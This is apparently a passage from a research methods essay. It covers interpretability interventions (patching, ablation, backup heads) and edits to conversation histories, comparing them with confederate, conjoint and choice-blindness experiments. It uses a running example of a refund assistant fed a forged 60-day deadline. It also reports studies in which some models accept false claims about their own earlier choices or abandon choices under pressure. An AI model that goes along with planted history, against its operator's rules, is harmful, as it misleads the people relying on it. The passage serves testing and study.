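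Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the measured effect of one component also includes its interactions with others. These interactions grow with the distance between the original state and the patched one, and nearly vanish where the network responds almost linearly. In the table's first row, an extreme case, neutralising either message alone changes the outcome by −1, and so does neutralising both together. The separate effects therefore add up to −2, and the interaction is +1.

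According to *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish* (2026), patching one part of a network generally can't show whether the effect would persist if another part changed too. Testing that requires making both changes together. To test two messages in a conversation history this way, a researcher needs four versions of the history: the original, one with only the first message changed, one with only the second changed, and one with both changed.

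### Removing a component

In an ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution instead of copying in a state from another prompt. They may set its activation to zero, or to its average over many prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, because nothing in training makes it a component's default value. The average can also be a value that the component never takes on a real prompt.

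Deleting a turn raises the same objection, which is why Mahale likens removing an agent's step to mean ablation. In his earlier work on networks, he compared pairs of analyses that differed in seven choices, including the ablation method, and the conclusion changed for 73.2% of the pairs.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show how an ablation can remove too much or too little. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 when the model reads a true statement and 1 when it reads the matching false one. The midpoint *m* is 2, and the difference Δ, false minus true, is −2. If researchers set the neuron to a value *v*, the dose of the original signal that remains is

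*λ* = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ.

The dose is 1 at the neuron's normal value for the true statement, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at its value for the false statement. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of 2 × 2/(−2) = −2, well past the false statement's −1. If the neuron's average over the whole dataset is 2.5, mean ablation gives a dose of 0.5 and leaves half the signal.

Removing the message with the false 60-day deadline is not a neutral change either, because the system prompt still gives 30 days, which is a clear reason for the model to refuse. To find out what the model does without any information about the deadline, the tester would also have to remove the rule from the system prompt.

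Copying in a state from a similar prompt usually disrupts the network less. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that this, like substituting a suitable average, removes only the information that varies between the prompts. Changing 60 to 30 in a message likewise keeps more of the original than replacing the whole message with "Acknowledged".

### When other components take over

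A component can be important even if removing it does little harm. GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three of its attention heads, which move information between tokens, help produce this answer. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three reduced the correct name's lead over the other name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads made up for most of the loss.

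*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes similar compensation between whole layers and raises the question of which component is then responsible, the one that normally performs the function or the one that takes over. The compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda put it at about 70% in that study, so removing the main component still had a visible effect.

Gong and colleagues looked for the backups by removing the three main heads, then removing each remaining head in turn and checking whether it mattered more than before. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network.

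Ahmad and colleagues dispute that backup components switch on when part of a model is damaged. They weakened the main signal in steps while four models judged statements true or false. Of 81 later components, 52 worked against the main signal, typically even in the undamaged model, and their opposition shrank roughly in proportion to the signal. The apparent repair may therefore be a loss of opposition. The evidence comes mostly from one task with a one-word answer, but seven attention heads in GPT-2 followed the same pattern on the name task. Under either explanation, removing one component can make it look less important than it is.

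Testers can apply the method of Gong and colleagues to conversations. Suppose the assistant gives the 60-day deadline in two messages and the model approves 90% of refunds. Neutralising either message alone lowers the rate only to 88%, but neutralising both lowers it to 20%. The second message's effect is 2 points while the first is intact and 68 points once the first is neutralised. Testers should therefore retest the other messages after neutralising a suspicious one. Conversations also allow a kind of backup that the network experiments don't, because the model can restate the missing deadline in a later reply.

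### States the network would not reach by itself

Even when two states are both natural, patching part of one into the other can produce an unnatural state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a circle in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius *r*, with one state at its right edge, (*r*, 0), and another at its top, (0, *r*). Combining the first state's horizontal coordinate with the second's vertical coordinate gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the circle, about 1.41*r* from its centre. Similarly, "Returns are accepted within 30 days" and "Great, it is unopened" are both ordinary messages, but they seldom occur together in the kettle conversation.

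Such states are harmless if the rest of the network ignores the unusual part. But Grant and colleagues also built a small network in which a patch produced the expected answer by activating a unit that was silent on every natural input. A researcher who saw only the answer would think the patch had revealed the normal mechanism.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers could detect when an intervention succeeds by activating an otherwise inactive pathway. They gave four language models hidden pathways that stayed inactive on all the test prompts. They then made about 1.4 million interventions and switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

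Measuring how far the patched state lay from natural ones did not help distinguish successes that used a hidden pathway from genuine ones. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures ranked the hidden-pathway success as more unusual only 21% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A better test was to restrict the later parts of the network to the values they take in natural runs with the same answer, then check whether the decision stayed the same. This worked well when individual units left their normal range, but less reliably when only their combination was unusual.

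In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task when a trained search had to avoid the directions that normally carry the answer. The risk of this seems greatest when someone searches for an intervention that works. A tester who tries many edits until the refunds stop is running a similar search, and should confirm the result with an edit chosen in advance.

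*Schrödinger's CoT* found a related problem in edited text. Some researchers check that their patches stay close to normal, and *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its patched states stayed within the range of natural variation. Liu and Chen's results suggest that this check is useful but not sufficient. For an edited conversation, the tester can also look at what happens after the edit. If the model normally refuses late returns by citing the date, but refuses after the edit because the conversation is confusing, it has reached the right answer through a different mechanism.

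### Edited replies and internal states in Qwen3-14B

Li and colleagues combined the two methods to see what their single-reply edits did inside Qwen3-14B. They used 603 edits from 118 conversations that involved function calls, code or table descriptions. The user's messages stayed the same after each edit, so they could compare the model's internal state at the end of each later user message with its state at the same point in the original conversation. They measured the difference as one minus the cosine similarity of the two states, so states that point in the same direction have a difference of 0.

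Across all the edits pooled together, beneficial edits were associated with smaller state changes than edits that had no effect on the score, by 0.0043, because the two groups contained different mixtures of tasks. Within the same conversation, beneficial edits were associated with larger changes than ineffective edits, by 0.0034 (95% interval 0.0012 to 0.0057). This difference remained when the comparison was between edits at similar positions.

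This comparison doesn't show that the state change caused the better score. The model had rewritten its later replies after each edit, so the text in its context had also changed by the time the researchers measured its state.

Li and colleagues therefore replaced the state at the last user message in the edited conversation with the one from the original, one layer at a time, and let the model write its answer. If the replaced state carried the benefit of the edit, this should remove some of that benefit. They tried this on two sets of table descriptions, with 33 and 43 pairs of edits. The effect had the same sign in both sets at 29 of the 40 layers, but in the second set the intervals for the layer ranges chosen in advance included zero. Replacing the state at only one position in the text may have weakened the effect, because the model could still draw on the edited conversation elsewhere.

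No single internal measurement identified the influential replies across tasks. The amount of attention on a reply did not distinguish beneficial edits from ineffective ones. A shift of attention across the earlier replies did so only for function calls, and the spread of state changes through the conversation did so only for code. Testers still have to edit a reply and rerun the conversation to find out whether it mattered.

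### Scripted partners

Psychologists control one side of a conversation by using confederates, people who pose as participants but follow a script. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, confederates all gave the same wrong answer about which of several lines matched another in length. Asch recorded how often the one real participant agreed with them. People who judged the lines without this pressure rarely made mistakes, so he could attribute most of the errors to the group's influence.

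Like a fixed set of user messages, a confederate's script sounds odd when the participant reacts unexpectedly, but a confederate who improvises treats each participant differently. Psychologists often interview participants afterwards to find out whether they suspected anything. Testers can ask a model the same thing, though its answer depends heavily on the wording.

Prefilling a conversation is like using a confederate, who can influence a participant but can't decide what the participant has already said, except that the tester can also write the model's earlier replies.

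### Varying several features at random

In a vignette experiment, people read a short description of a person or situation and make a judgement about it. Researchers vary details at random. A conjoint experiment varies many features at once, such as the age, party and profession of a political candidate. Researchers can then estimate the average marginal component effect, which is the change in the outcome when one feature changes, averaged over the values of the other features.

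Suppose a tester varies the deadline and the promise of a full refund in the kettle conversation and gets these approval rates:

| | With the promise | Without the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 60-day deadline | 90% | 50% |
| 30-day deadline | 70% | 10% |

The false deadline adds 20 points when the history also contains the promise and 40 when it doesn't. If half the histories contain the promise, the deadline's average effect is 30 points. If 90% do, the average is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 40 = 22 points. The tester therefore has to report how often each feature appeared, and ideally each should appear as often as it does in real use.

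This design suits language models. A person can judge only a limited number of descriptions, and the earlier ones may affect the later judgements. A tester can give a model every combination hundreds of times, each time with none of the others in its context.

Random assignment helps less when the features being studied are part of a longer text. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) explains that researchers can usually randomise which text people read, but not the individual features within it, which are called latent treatments. The paper draws on work by Fong and Grimmer, who showed that the estimates are valid only if any unmeasured features that affect the response are uncorrelated with the measured ones.

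Suppose the tester collects assistant messages that the model wrote itself and sorts them by deadline. A 60-day deadline really adds 20 points to the approval rate, and a friendly tone adds 30. If 80% of the 60-day messages are friendly but only 30% of the 30-day ones are, the difference between the two groups will be

20 + 30 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 35 points.

Assigning the messages at random doesn't remove the extra 15 points, and neither does adding more runs, because the friendly tone always comes with the deadline. The tester can write friendly and neutral versions of each deadline and use them equally often, but this balances only the features the tester has thought of. Repeating the experiment with several independently written sets of messages makes it less likely that an unnoticed feature explains the result.

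### Choices people did not make

Choice blindness experiments are the closest parallel to a supplied assistant turn. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people each saw 15 pairs of photographs of women and chose the face they found more attractive in each pair. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

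Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Adding those they reported later raised the figure to at most 26%. They were no better at noticing swaps between dissimilar faces than between similar ones, though they noticed more when they had unlimited time to choose. Some explained their choice with a feature that only the face they had rejected had. Others described the face they had chosen, such as one participant who said the woman had smiled, although the woman in the photograph in front of them looked solemn.

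Testers could classify a model's explanations in the same way. If a model defends a supplied choice with reasons that fit only the other option, it may retain some of its usual preference even though it doesn't report any tampering.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the design with 50 people who compared pairs of AI replies, as people do to produce training data for chat models. On 200 trials, the next page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants detected 9% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four swaps they were shown.

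Wu also tested 15 language models, but changed the procedure. Each model chose a reply, and the next user message calmly attributed the opposite choice to it. The real choice stayed in the conversation, where the model could reread it. Nine models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six did so in 4.1% to 33.0%.

In another version, the first turn gave the model's choice without reasons. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false attribution in 51.7% of trials, up from 1.5%. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15 models, while six rejected the false attribution almost every time in both versions. Wu also tested open pressure, in which the user correctly stated the model's choice but urged it to reconsider. The median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time, so a model can abandon a choice without being misled about what it chose.

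These results measure whether a model corrects a user who misstates the record. In the original experiment, the participant could rely only on memory. A tester would have to replace the model's recorded choice itself to come closer to those conditions, as in the experiments on prefill awareness.

Whether a model treats a choice as its own can also affect what it does next. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025) reports that a model kept its first answer more often when that answer was visible. This tendency disappeared when the researchers labelled the answer as another model's. The model then switched answers in 33.2% of cases with the first answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, a difference that could be due to chance. Khullar and colleagues found that such labels made little difference to how models rated work, but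 they did not measure whether models changed an answer. People can also become attached to a choice they never made. Wu cites later work in which researchers swapped the faces participants had chosen for different ones, which influenced what the participants chose afterwards.

### Running the same participant again

A person who has noticed one swap can't go back to being unsuspecting, so Johansson and colleagues also analysed their results without the trials after each participant's first detection. This lowered the detection rate further. With a model, a tester can start every trial from the same history, so noticing one altered turn doesn't affect the next trial. The tester can also show the model its real choice in one run and the swapped choice in another, and compare what it does.

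However, running the same model a thousand times does not replace testing many participants, because it measures that model more precisely but gives little evidence of how another model would react. Johansson and colleagues tested 120 people, whereas Wu's thousands of trials covered only 15 language models.
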